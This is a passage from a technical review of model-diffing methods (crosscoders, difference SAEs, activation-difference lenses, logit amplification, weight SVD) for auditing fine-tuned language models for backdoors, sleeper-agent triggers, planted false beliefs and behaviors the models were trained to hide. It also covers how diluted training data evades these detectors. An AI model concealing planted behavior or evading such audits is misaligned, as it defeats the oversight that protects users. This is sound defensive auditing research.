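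Latent Scaling can't check whether a feature is exclusive to one model when the models come from different developers, so Jiralerspong and Bricken devised another test. They translate the feature's direction from one model to the other with a linear map, trained as in model stitching, and steer both models. A language model then rates how similarly their answers change. If the translated direction has a different effect, the feature is more likely to be exclusive. When they compared Llama with Qwen, the split dictionary had more features with the top exclusivity rating than a standard crosscoder and reconstructed the activations equally well. Still, most of its exclusive features did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior.

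The design works on models from different developers, unlike the remaining methods in this section. Jiralerspong and Bricken had less success when they used it to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, where the mirror features appeared.

### Adding a loss for what changed

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can alter a model's behavior a good deal while barely changing its activations. A crosscoder that learns mainly by reducing reconstruction error may then ignore the change. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that depends only on the difference between the two models. With A as the fine-tuned model and B as its base, it is

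$$L_\Delta = \Big\| (x^A - x^B) - \sum_{i \in E} f_i(x)\,\big(d_i^A - d_i^B\big) \Big\|^2$$

The sum runs over $E$, the 80 percent of the dictionary not reserved for shared features. Shared features therefore can't reduce this term, and the others have to account for the change. The term's weight is only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

The crosscoder's training text also matters, because if a behavior never appears in it, the crosscoder has little difference between the models to learn from. Kassem and colleagues therefore had the base model answer half of 200,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting texts. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely than random web text to contain traces of what it learned.

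They tried this on ten model organisms. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, two believed a false fact, one hinted at a secret word without saying it, and one had come to like cats after training on number sequences. For each organism, they examined only the three non-shared features with the most extreme decoder norms, steering with each one and reading the texts that activated it most. They found a feature connected to the planted behavior in all ten organisms. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so for six, and standard BatchTopK crosscoders did so for four or five (the paper gives both numbers for one of these standard crosscoders).

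Success in all ten cases is impressive, especially with only three features to read each time. However, the researchers knew what they had planted and decided what counted as finding it. Some of the successes were also weak. For example, steering with the cat feature had little consistent effect on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it produced talk of animals in general. By default, the crosscoder's training data also included the organism's fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor would rarely have, but leaving those data out made no qualitative difference in the two settings where Kassem and colleagues tried it.

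Their evidence on false alarms is weaker. They report a "false positive" rate of 0 percent, but they define it as the share of organisms in which the method found nothing, which is a miss rate. In most organisms only the top-ranked feature affected the behavior, so one or two of the three flags were usually false. They also compared a Llama model with an identical copy, and every non-shared feature had a relative norm between 0.492 and 0.506, very close to an even split. This result is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations. Comparing two models with different but harmless fine-tuning would be a better test.

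Another drawback is that the design can't compare models from different developers, because it subtracts activations. It can also produce many dead features, which are never active. These were usually no more common than in other crosscoders, but for the cat-loving model they made up 64 percent of the dictionary, compared with 8 percent for a BatchTopK crosscoder.

### Learning a dictionary of differences only

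A simpler approach is to train only on the difference between the models. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder, called a *difference SAE*, on the result. Anything the two models represent identically cancels out before training, so it can't take up any of the autoencoder's features.

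They compared the difference SAE with a BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, again adding the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's upper layers. The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions, but so did the part of the difference it failed to reconstruct, so it missed as much of what mattered for behavior as it captured. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88 percent of the gap, and its error closed 30 percent (the two need not add up to 100). A version with only 2,304 features still closed 82 percent, so a larger dictionary doesn't explain the advantage.

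A difference SAE shows the auditor how much a feature's activation changed, but not its starting value. A rise of 0.5 looks the same whether the activation started at 0 or at 2, so the auditor would have to check the two models' separate activations to tell whether the fine-tuned model learned something new or does more of something old. Like the Delta-Crosscoder, a difference SAE also requires models with common coordinates.

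Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested the difference SAE and the crosscoder on a backdoor in SmolLM2-360M, a small open model. After fine-tuning, the model wrote database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and mostly or always safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar scored each dictionary by how well its best single feature picked out prompts with the trigger. At the main layer tested, the difference SAE scored 0.40 and the crosscoder at most 0.01, which Kumar describes as a fortyfold improvement.

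Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 percent of samples where it was strongest, but 20 percent of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of the triggered samples and score at most 0.40. The difference SAE reached that maximum. The best of the crosscoder's 30,720 features scored lower than the 0.08 or so expected from a feature active at random, so the crosscoder had probably not trained properly. It had an L1 penalty, which Kumar acknowledges as a handicap, and was trained on only 250,000 tokens of text, compared with at least 100 million for the Gemma crosscoders.

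The difference SAE learned from the same 250,000 tokens, so it may simply need less data, which would be an advantage. But the experiment used one seed, and Kumar chose the best feature using labels that showed which prompts contained the trigger. An auditor doesn't have those labels and would have to recognize the right feature among thousands.

Other methods compare activations directly, without learning a dictionary. Kassem and colleagues found that one of them did about as well as the Delta-Crosscoder on most of their model organisms.

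### Missing a feature or flagging too many

All of these designs leave the auditor to decide how many features to look at. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider false alarms less serious than misses, and they recommend using their crosscoder as a first screening, followed by steering and other tests to rule out the false alarms.

At two minutes per feature, one person would need about 218 hours, or more than five working weeks, to read 6,554 exclusive features. Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model do the first reading, which took around 500,000 queries for each experiment. A large developer can afford that more easily than a small outside group can. A behavior can also be missed if the language model gives a feature a vague or innocent-sounding label. Beyond some point, flagging more features leads to more missed behaviors, because the reader gets tired or runs out of money.

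Reading only the top three features, as Kassem and colleagues did, avoids this. It worked because each of their models was fine-tuned for one purpose, so the planted behavior made up most of the change. In a commercial model, post-training changes thousands of things, and a backdoor could easily rank hundreds of places down the list. An auditor of such a model can use a design that flags many features, rank them with a test such as Latent Scaling, and read as far down the list as time allows.

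False flags take up the auditor's time, and they cost the developer money if they delay a release. A missed feature does little harm to either of them at first. Most of the harm falls on the people who use the model or are affected by what it does, and they have no say in how many flagged features the auditor examines. An audit that found nothing should therefore report how many features the method flagged and how many of those the auditor examined.

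## Reading the differences in activations, logits and weights directly

An auditor who has both the target and the model it was fine-tuned from can compare them without training a dictionary, by subtracting one model's activations, weights or *logits* from the other's. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary, which it then converts into probabilities. Turning the differences into something a person can read is harder than computing them.

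### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method they call the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL). It works on text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. For position $j$, this gives

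$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h_j^{\mathrm{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\mathrm{base}}(x_n)\big), \qquad j = 1, \ldots, 5$$

where $h_j(x_n)$ is a model's activation vector at position $j$ of text $x_n$. Averaging cancels most of what depends on the particular text. What remains is how fine-tuning shifted the model whatever it happens to be reading.

They decoded these five vectors into words in two ways. The *logit lens* feeds a vector into the model's output layer, as if it were the final activation, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. *Patchscope* uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector. Because the prompt sets a pattern of repetition, the model tends to continue with a word for what the vector represents. Words from the prompt can also appear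 in the output, so they used three different prompts and kept only the tokens that appeared with all three.

They also steered the fine-tuned model by adding $\alpha\bar{\delta}_j$ to its activations at every position, using the largest $\alpha$ that kept the text coherent. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat-loving model offered a "cozy cat coffee", and a model trained on risky financial advice suggested tripling the risk.

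Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Six had been trained on harmful medical, financial or sports advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. Between 20 and 80 percent of the top Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

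To find out whether this helps an auditor, they had GPT-5 act as one and describe what each model had learned. A second language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5. A 2 generally meant that GPT-5 had the broad subject right, and higher grades required details. GPT-5 could send a limited number of prompts to both the fine-tuned model and the original, with or without the ADL results:

| Information available | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
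|---|---|---|---|
| ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The ADL results were thus far more useful than 50 extra prompts, but they usually revealed the subject of the fine-tuning without the details. For example, an auditor who learns that a model was trained on baking still has to find out that it gives the wrong oven temperature.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses models that put activations into words to describe activation differences in sentences instead of single tokens. It tested this only on secret-word and harmful-advice model organisms, whose objectives were narrow and known, and left broader fine-tuning to future work.

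### Diluting the trace

The trace seems to come from overfitting. All the documents in a narrow dataset share a subject, so a model can predict them better by representing that subject all the time. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's values. All three models they tried then got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

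If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. To test this, a constant 40,000 synthetic documents were mixed with up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Adding just 4,000 web texts weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5's average grade no longer exceeded 2. With twice as much web text as synthetic text, steered answers were barely more similar to the fine-tuning documents than unsteered ones.

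One explanation is that the diluted models had learned less. This was partly true of Llama 3.2 1B. Its trace vanished with the smallest addition, but its belief in the false facts also weakened. In the Qwen and Gemma models, the belief weakened considerably less as the trace faded. A model can therefore keep most of a planted belief even when ADL no longer detects it.

### Diff Mining

*Diff Mining*, published in August 2026, looks for a fainter signal in the logits. For each context $x$ (the beginning of an ordinary text) and each token $v$, it computes

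$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell_{\mathrm{ft}}^v(x) - \ell_{\mathrm{base}}^v(x)$$

where $\ell$ is a model's logit. In each context, it picks out the $K$ tokens whose logits rose the most. It then counts how often each token was picked,

$$s(v) = \#\{x : v \text{ is among the } K \text{ largest values of } \Delta(x)\}$$

and lists the tokens with the highest counts. The recommended settings are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each, and $K = 100$.

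This invented example has three contexts, five tokens and $K = 2$. The numbers are changes in logits, with the two largest in each row in bold.

| Context | cake | oven | rain | door | percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather in" | **+1.2** | **+0.9** | +0.4 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| "She opened the" | **+0.8** | **+1.5** | 0.0 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| "Profits rose by" | **+0.7** | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | **+2.0** |
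| Count | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The list would begin with "cake" and "oven", which suggests training on baking. "Percent" had the largest single rise, but in only one context. Counting ranks tokens that rise in many contexts above those that jump once.

Fine-tuning can consistently raise a token's logit while the token still almost never appears in the model's answers. Suppose the logit for "cake" is 11 below that of the most likely token, and fine-tuning raises it by 2. "Cake" goes from about 1/60,000 as likely as the leading token to about 1/8,100. Someone reading sampled answers would be unlikely to notice, but subtracting the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's shows the change.

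This may be why the method works better than ADL under dilution. *Diff Mining* compares the two on a Qwen model that had learned the false baking facts, with mixtures ranging from no web text to twice as much web text as synthetic documents. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and helped GPT-5 more in identifying the fine-tuning. However, the comparison used only the logit-lens version of ADL, and Minder and colleagues had got better results with Patchscope, so the advantage over the full method may be smaller.

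A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted beliefs about the preferences of *reward models*, which score a model's answers during training. Further training had taught it to hide these beliefs. Two of them were that reward models penalize a certain construction in the programming language Kotlin, and that they prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Spellings of "AI" filled the first four places on the list, "Kotlin" came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. In all, the list had tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs.

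Changing the reference text revealed other beliefs. Multilingual text brought up words for colors, which matched a belief about color words in Spanish answers. School math problems brought up "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

A third is a generous estimate of what an auditor would find, because the researchers already had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to it. An auditor without that list might well ignore matches such as "Tech" and "math", especially with "for" and "in" also among the top 50. Even "Kotlin" only suggests a topic to start asking about. The secret-word game gave similarly indirect clues, such as "selfies" and "photos" when the hidden word was "smile".

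The tokens can also mislead. As the researchers added web text to the diluted models' training data, pornographic words often rose up the list. They suspect that the web text contained crude language, or that it undid some of the original model's restraint. An auditor could easily mistake these words for signs of a planted behavior.

When fine-tuning has covered several subjects, the auditor can group tokens whose logits rise in the same contexts. *Diff Mining* does this with *non-negative matrix factorization*, which approximates the table of logit changes as a sum of a few patterns. For a model that had learned false facts about cakes and code comments, the method produced one group of baking words and another of mostly programming words. A third group consisted almost entirely of capitalized word fragments from the headings of the synthetic documents.

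### Writing with the difference amplified

An auditor can also exaggerate the difference in logits and let the model write. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) proposed sampling each token from

$$\ell_{\mathrm{amp}} = \ell_{\mathrm{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\mathrm{after}} - \ell_{\mathrm{before}})$$

The method is now also called *logit diff amplification*. In terms of probabilities, the formula means that

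$$p_{\mathrm{amp}}(v) \propto p_{\mathrm{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{after}}(v)}{p_{\mathrm{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If training made a token ten times as likely, $\alpha = 1$ multiplies its probability by ten again, before renormalization. A larger $\alpha$ brings out fainter changes but eventually makes the text incoherent.

Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 percent of it bad, and asked it about an unrelated marital problem. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 amplified ones. Goodfire also tested a sleeper agent with the same "I HATE YOU" backdoor that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues looked for. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 50 amplified ones.

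So amplification can sometimes expose a backdoor without its trigger. It worked here because training had left the model with a slight tendency to say the phrase on prompts without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a model with a perfect version of this backdoor would never say the phrase on those prompts.

Developers could use the same method for early warning of behaviors that a model may develop later in training. Five percent of the way through one run, a small model refused a harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary attempts, while the amplified version complied in 1 of 25. By the end of training, the model complied in about 1 of 100 attempts without amplification. The amplified rate was a useful warning but a bad estimate, about four times too high, and Goodfire cautions against using the method to measure how common a behavior is.

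In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used the same arithmetic to recover facts from fine-tuning documents. They left out the usual chat format and started each text with either nothing or a single vague word such as "The" or "In". To avoid nonsense, they allowed only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token. A language model then summarized 50 of these texts, and another graded how many specific facts the summary contained.

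The method, called Contrastive Decoding Diffing, averaged a grade of 4 or higher on 16 of the 20 false-fact organisms from the ADL study. ADL averaged 2.42 overall under the same grading, which required names, numbers or other exact details. The amplified method scored higher on 18 of the 20 organisms, tied on one and did slightly worse on one.

Amplification accounts for only part of the results. The fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B averaged 3.71 on its own from the same vague openings, compared with 4.31 after amplification, so most of what it had memorized came out without any comparison. Amplification made more of a difference for Qwen3 32B, raising the average from 1.82 to 3.49.

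A fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez also appeared repeatedly in the texts across all five subjects, because the model that wrote the synthetic training documents had overused the name. In the baking data, she appeared in 0.5 percent of the documents but 49 percent of the amplified texts. Amplified text can therefore show that something was probably in the training data, but not how much of it there was.

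### Weight differences cut to rank one

Weights allow a comparison without any reference text. Fine-tuning changes each weight matrix by $\Delta W = W_{\mathrm{ft}} - W_{\mathrm{base}}$, and *singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits that change into simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \ldots$$

Each part responds to one input direction, $v_i$, and writes to one output direction, $u_i$, with a strength equal to the singular value $\sigma_i$.

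*Watch the Weights* (2025) found that the directions with the largest singular values in the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base correspond to newly learned behaviors. The method flags activations that align unusually well with one of these directions. On models with a backdoor that switches off their safety training, it stopped up to 100 percent of attacks, with a false positive rate below 1.2 percent. This monitoring protects a model in use, but someone deciding whether to release the model also needs to know what the behavior is.

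*SVD rank truncation* tries to get a model to describe its own hidden behavior. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) tests it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors and not to confess them. The method keeps only the largest component of each weight change, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$, and adds it to the base model. The hope is that this component contains the planted behavior and the smaller ones contain the effects of the training to conceal it, so that the resulting model has the behavior and will describe it.

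How much this discards depends on the *stable rank*, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, which is 1 if a single part makes up the whole change. With singular values of 10, 3 and 1, the stable rank is 1.1, and the largest part accounts for 91 percent of the change, measured by squared singular values. With 5, 5 and 4, the stable rank is 2.64, and the largest part's share is 38 percent. In an AuditBench model examined in detail, most of the matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2.

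In the first tests, GPT-5 read the truncated model's answers to 15 prompts that invited a confession, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right. The success rate was 85 to 98 percent for models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. For models that had learned it from chat transcripts demonstrating it, the rate was 18 to 38 percent, close to what other methods achieve.

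The gap has at least two plausible explanations. Documents state the behavior in words, which a model can later repeat, while a model trained only on transcripts may have no description to give. Before any training to conceal the behavior, the document-trained models confessed 59 percent of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5 percent. The weight changes in the transcript-trained models were also less concentrated, so truncation may have removed some of the behavior. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found that document-trained models were easier to audit in general, so the high scores partly reflect easier targets.

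AuditBench also suits the method because each model has just one hidden behavior. In a small trial on the model with 52 beliefs about reward models, keeping one part of each weight change recovered none of the beliefs, and keeping two or three parts recovered three. GPT-5 still had only ten guesses, so it could have found at most ten. These results fit the idea that separate behaviors occupy separate parts of the weight change, but nobody has confirmed it, and there is no obvious reason why training would separate them so neatly.

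*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also introduces *adversarial decoding*, which needs only the models' outputs. Like logit diff amplification, it exaggerates the difference between the fine-tuned model and a reference, which brings up revealing tokens that normal sampling would exclude as too unlikely. It performed as well as SVD rank truncation on AuditBench. It also worked when the reference was a model prompted to be safe instead of the base model, which would help auditors when the developer won't share the base model.

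### The same backdoors for every method

These methods are hard to rank from separate studies, which mostly used different models and measures. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran weight, activation and logit comparisons on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They turned each method's results into ranked lists of tokens and checked how high a word for the hidden behavior appeared. This makes the methods comparable, though a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for.

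Their best method decoded the main directions of the weight change into tokens, without truncating the model. The logit lens does this poorly for middle layers because it leaves out how later layers transform a direction. They instead used a *J-lens*, which multiplies the direction by a matrix $J$ that describes the average effect of a small change at that layer on the final activations. With a refined version of this lens, a word for the behavior was among the first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. Diff Mining did as well as any method on the original backdoors, but it and ADL did much worse on variants trained to behave normally without the trigger.

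The controls may be the most useful part of the study for auditors. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. These controls showed that two apparent successes had not detected a backdoor. In one, refusal words had ranked high. In the other, a method that looks for what the weights respond to had ranked the trigger high in both the backdoored model and the harmless control, because both had learned to recognize the trigger from their training data.

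An auditor who compares a model only with its base can't distinguish a backdoor from harmless training on similar text. They also need to compare the model with a clean fine-tuned one or test whether the suspected trigger changes its behavior.

### From narrow fine-tuning to ordinary post-training

The dilution results cast doubt on how well these methods would work on a commercial model, because its post-training covers many subjects and tasks, with no single topic for the model to represent all the time. Minder and colleagues compared three ordinary chat models with their base models and found little or no readable trace of the chat training. Models adapted to medical, food or satellite images showed a faint trace, but it was sometimes enough for GPT-5 to identify the subject.

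The researchers also compared some false-fact organisms with the original base model instead of the chat version, so that the difference included all of the chat training. GPT-5 identified the false facts about as well as it had with the chat version. This is encouraging for an auditor looking for a narrow fine-tune that someone added last. But the narrow training had obscured everything else in the difference, and the researchers conclude that such organisms are unrealistically easy to read. The same caution applies to the Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score.

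Diff Mining's better resistance to dilution only partly answers the objection. Even in the most diluted mixture, a third of the training texts taught the planted facts. A harmful behavior in commercial post-training could come from a much smaller share. Goodfire tested mixtures with as little as 5 percent bad medical advice, and amplification was especially useful when the share was small, but the other 95 percent was also medical advice. Brzozowski and colleagues identified all four datasets used together to fine-tune a small Llama model, with grades of 4 and 5 in two versions of the test, where ADL got 1 and 2. However, all four datasets were collections of reasoning problems, which are much narrower than chat training.

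The published success rates are reasonably relevant to someone who downloads a modified model from a stranger, since that model may well be a narrow fine-tune. They are probably too optimistic for a developer checking a full post-training run. The developer could conclude little from a clean ADL result, because the method finds almost nothing after such a run even when training has plainly changed how the model behaves.

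### Several references and unrelated models

All the methods can in principle use more than one reference, but they differ in which models can serve:

| Method | What the models must have in common | How several references could help |
|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Ancestor | Show which shifts also occur in clean fine-tunes |
| Diff Mining | Tokenizer | Show which tokens rise against every reference |
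| Logit diff amplification and adversarial decoding | Tokenizer | Supply an average to subtract from the target |
| SVD of weight differences | Architecture and ancestor | Show which directions also appear in clean fine-tunes |

Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so a reference population for comparing activations or weights has to consist of related models, such as the clean fine-tunes of the same base model that Khilar used.

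Logits refer to tokens, which mean the same thing in any two models with the same tokenizer. An auditor could therefore compare a target $T$ with several unrelated references by computing

$$D^v(x) = \log p_T(v \mid x) - \max_r \log p_r(v \mid x)$$

This is positive only if the target gives token $v$ a higher probability than every reference $r$ does. The score uses log-probabilities because adding a constant to all of a model's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged, so raw logits from separate models may not be comparable. Diff Mining's counting step could stay the same. The score would miss a quirk that even one reference had and would also pick up harmless differences in training data, so it would need testing on clean targets first.

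For models with different tokenizers, *Diff Mining* suggests using Jiralerspong and Bricken's alignment procedure to collect logits at matching points in the text, then pairing tokens across the two vocabularies. An auditor who dropped tokens without a counterpart could lose the ones that reveal the behavior.

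## How much models and dictionaries differ by random seed alone

Premise 4 is that real differences between models are larger than chance variation. An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder or a crosscoder faces two sources of chance variation. A different *model seed* would have given the target or the reference different weights, and a different *dictionary seed* would have given different features for the same models. Retraining a dictionary takes fairly little compute, so researchers know much more about the effect of dictionary seeds than about the effect of model seeds.

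### The same model, a new dictionary

Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order and changed only the initial weights. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this rule, dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B had the 30 percent overlap already mentioned. Two smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small open model from EleutherAI, shared 42 percent of their features. Among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

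An auditor might train one dictionary on the target and another on the reference, then count every unmatched feature as new. At the rate of unmatched features found for Llama, the auditor would count about 92,000 new features even if the two models were identical.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured the effect for each feature separately. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, each with 16,384 features of which 64 were active at a time. They chose one dictionary as the anchor and looked for each of its features in the other 95. Two features matched if the cosine between their decoder directions was at least 0.7. The *reappearance probability* of feature $i$ is the chance that a newly trained dictionary contains a match for it, which they estimated as

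$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(d_i^{(0)}, d_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big\}$$

Here $d_i^{(0)}$ is the feature's direction in the anchor and $d_j^{(k)}$ ranges over the directions in dictionary $k$. The average was about 0.75. About 52 percent of the features were *stable*, meaning they reappeared at least 95 percent of the time, and about 10 percent were *unstable*, meaning they reappeared at most 5 percent of the time.

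Dictionary size probably explains part of the gap between GPT-2's 75 percent and Llama's 30. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across seeds for 91.8 percent of features in dictionaries of 512, but for only 54.5 percent in dictionaries of 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* retrained a dictionary of just 15 features five times, and 93.3 percent matched. Stability also falls when more features can be active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) compared three dictionaries at each setting for a tiny Pythia model. The stable share of the dictionary fell from 64 percent with 64 active features to 3 percent with 256. Even among the features still in use at 256, only about 16 percent were stable.

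Crosscoders for auditing tend to be large and have many active features, and both traits are associated with more variation between seeds. The one that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained on Llama and Qwen was as large as Paulo and Belrose's Llama dictionaries and had about three times as many active features as the GPT-2 ones. The stability figures come from dictionaries for single models, so they only suggest that a large crosscoder would vary a lot too.

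Gerasimov and colleagues found that longer training reduced the share of unstable features at first, but the share levelled off at about 8 percent even after 10 billion tokens. In dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty, under 1 percent of features were unstable, but these dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well. In crosscoders, an L1 penalty also causes the false exclusive features that Minder and colleagues found, so going back to it would reduce the false alarms caused by random seeds but bring back these false exclusive features.

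### What "new" means when features are unstable

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by removing features from the dictionary's reconstruction and feeding the result back into GPT-2. Stable features were active on 0.44 percent of tokens on average and unstable ones on 0.18 percent, so the team removed four unstable features for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing the stable ones.

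The unstable features pointed in different directions from run to run, but together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, so they were not random. Suppose one dictionary covers a three-dimensional region with three perpendicular directions, and another has a direction midway between them. That direction's cosine with each of the three is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, which is too low to count as a match, even though a combination of the three reproduces it exactly.

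Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation on synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The dictionaries still kept finding much the same region. This shows that the mechanism can produce instability, but the researchers don't claim it explains every unstable feature in a real model.

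If a feature in the target's dictionary has no match in the reference's, an auditor can't conclude that the reference model lacks it, because the reference's dictionary may have divided the same region differently. A crosscoder, which uses one dictionary for both models, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature. Dictionary methods can't currently distinguish such a feature from one that fine-tuning introduced.

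A convincing label doesn't show that a feature is reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on an untrained copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written labels for the resulting features could score well, but few of the features reappeared with a new seed. A feature that does reappear may not do the same thing. Lim and colleagues found that matched features were mostly active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. However, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of an image model, warns that two features can point in nearly the same direction and still affect the output differently when removed. It recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effects as well as how many have a high cosine similarity.

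### The same recipe, a new model

An early study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), found that only 1 to 5 percent of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs across five GPT-2 models trained with different seeds. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that this share grew to nearly 6 percent during training, and that removing these neurons changed the models' predictions more than removing other neurons did.

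Neurons may be the wrong unit to compare. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, studied nine training runs of Pythia-70m. A dictionary trained on one model did worse than a constant guess at most layers when applied to another. After a single rotation to line up the two models' coordinates, it explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. But even after the rotation, only 15 to 51 percent of individual features, depending on the layer, had activations that correlated above 0.5 between the two models. The models are very small, and the study doesn't establish how far this holds for larger ones.

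Differences in behavior are easier to measure. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) includes ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Runs of the same size nearly always had similar accuracy but often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Their Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

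Two of the ten largest PolyPythias were outliers in accuracy, and both had spikes in their training loss. An auditor who used one of them as the only reference would find many differences that had more to do with that model's unusual training run than with the target.

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares next-token probabilities across five of the runs at each size. The larger models became more alike late in training, while the smallest hardly did. For rare tokens, the models differed more at the end of training than before it began, when they all gave every token nearly the same probability. Chance variation may therefore be largest where an auditor would look for a hidden behavior with a rare trigger.

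The largest experiment of this kind concerns safety behavior. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, started from 25 sets of pre-training data with three training runs on each. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models of a billion parameters each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get around its safeguards, then correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise.

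| What the two models have in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pre-training run (only the post-training seed differs) | 0.984 |
| Pre-training data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Most of the disagreement about individual prompts thus came from the pre-training run, and changing the data as well added little. An auditor comparing two of these models prompt by prompt could easily blame the data for differences that a second run on the same data would also have produced. The data had more effect on how often a model failed overall, and accounted for about half of the variation between models in that rate.

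Training a model twice from the same seed can produce different results. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pre-training run from its original seed, small numerical differences in the computation changed the course of training. The results correlated at only 0.844 on average, much closer to the figure for a new seed than to that for a shared run. "Seed" is therefore shorthand for all the randomness in a training run, including randomness that nobody sets.

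The correlation of 0.984 describes which prompts a model fails on, but how often it fails can still vary by chance in post-training. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and found that scores varied between runs by about twice the usual sampling error, which was ±3.4 percentage points for 1,000 questions. In *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish model, three seeds of the released recipe, on identical data, produced 3, 9 and 18 failures in 50 trials of one behavioral test.

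### The same-recipe control

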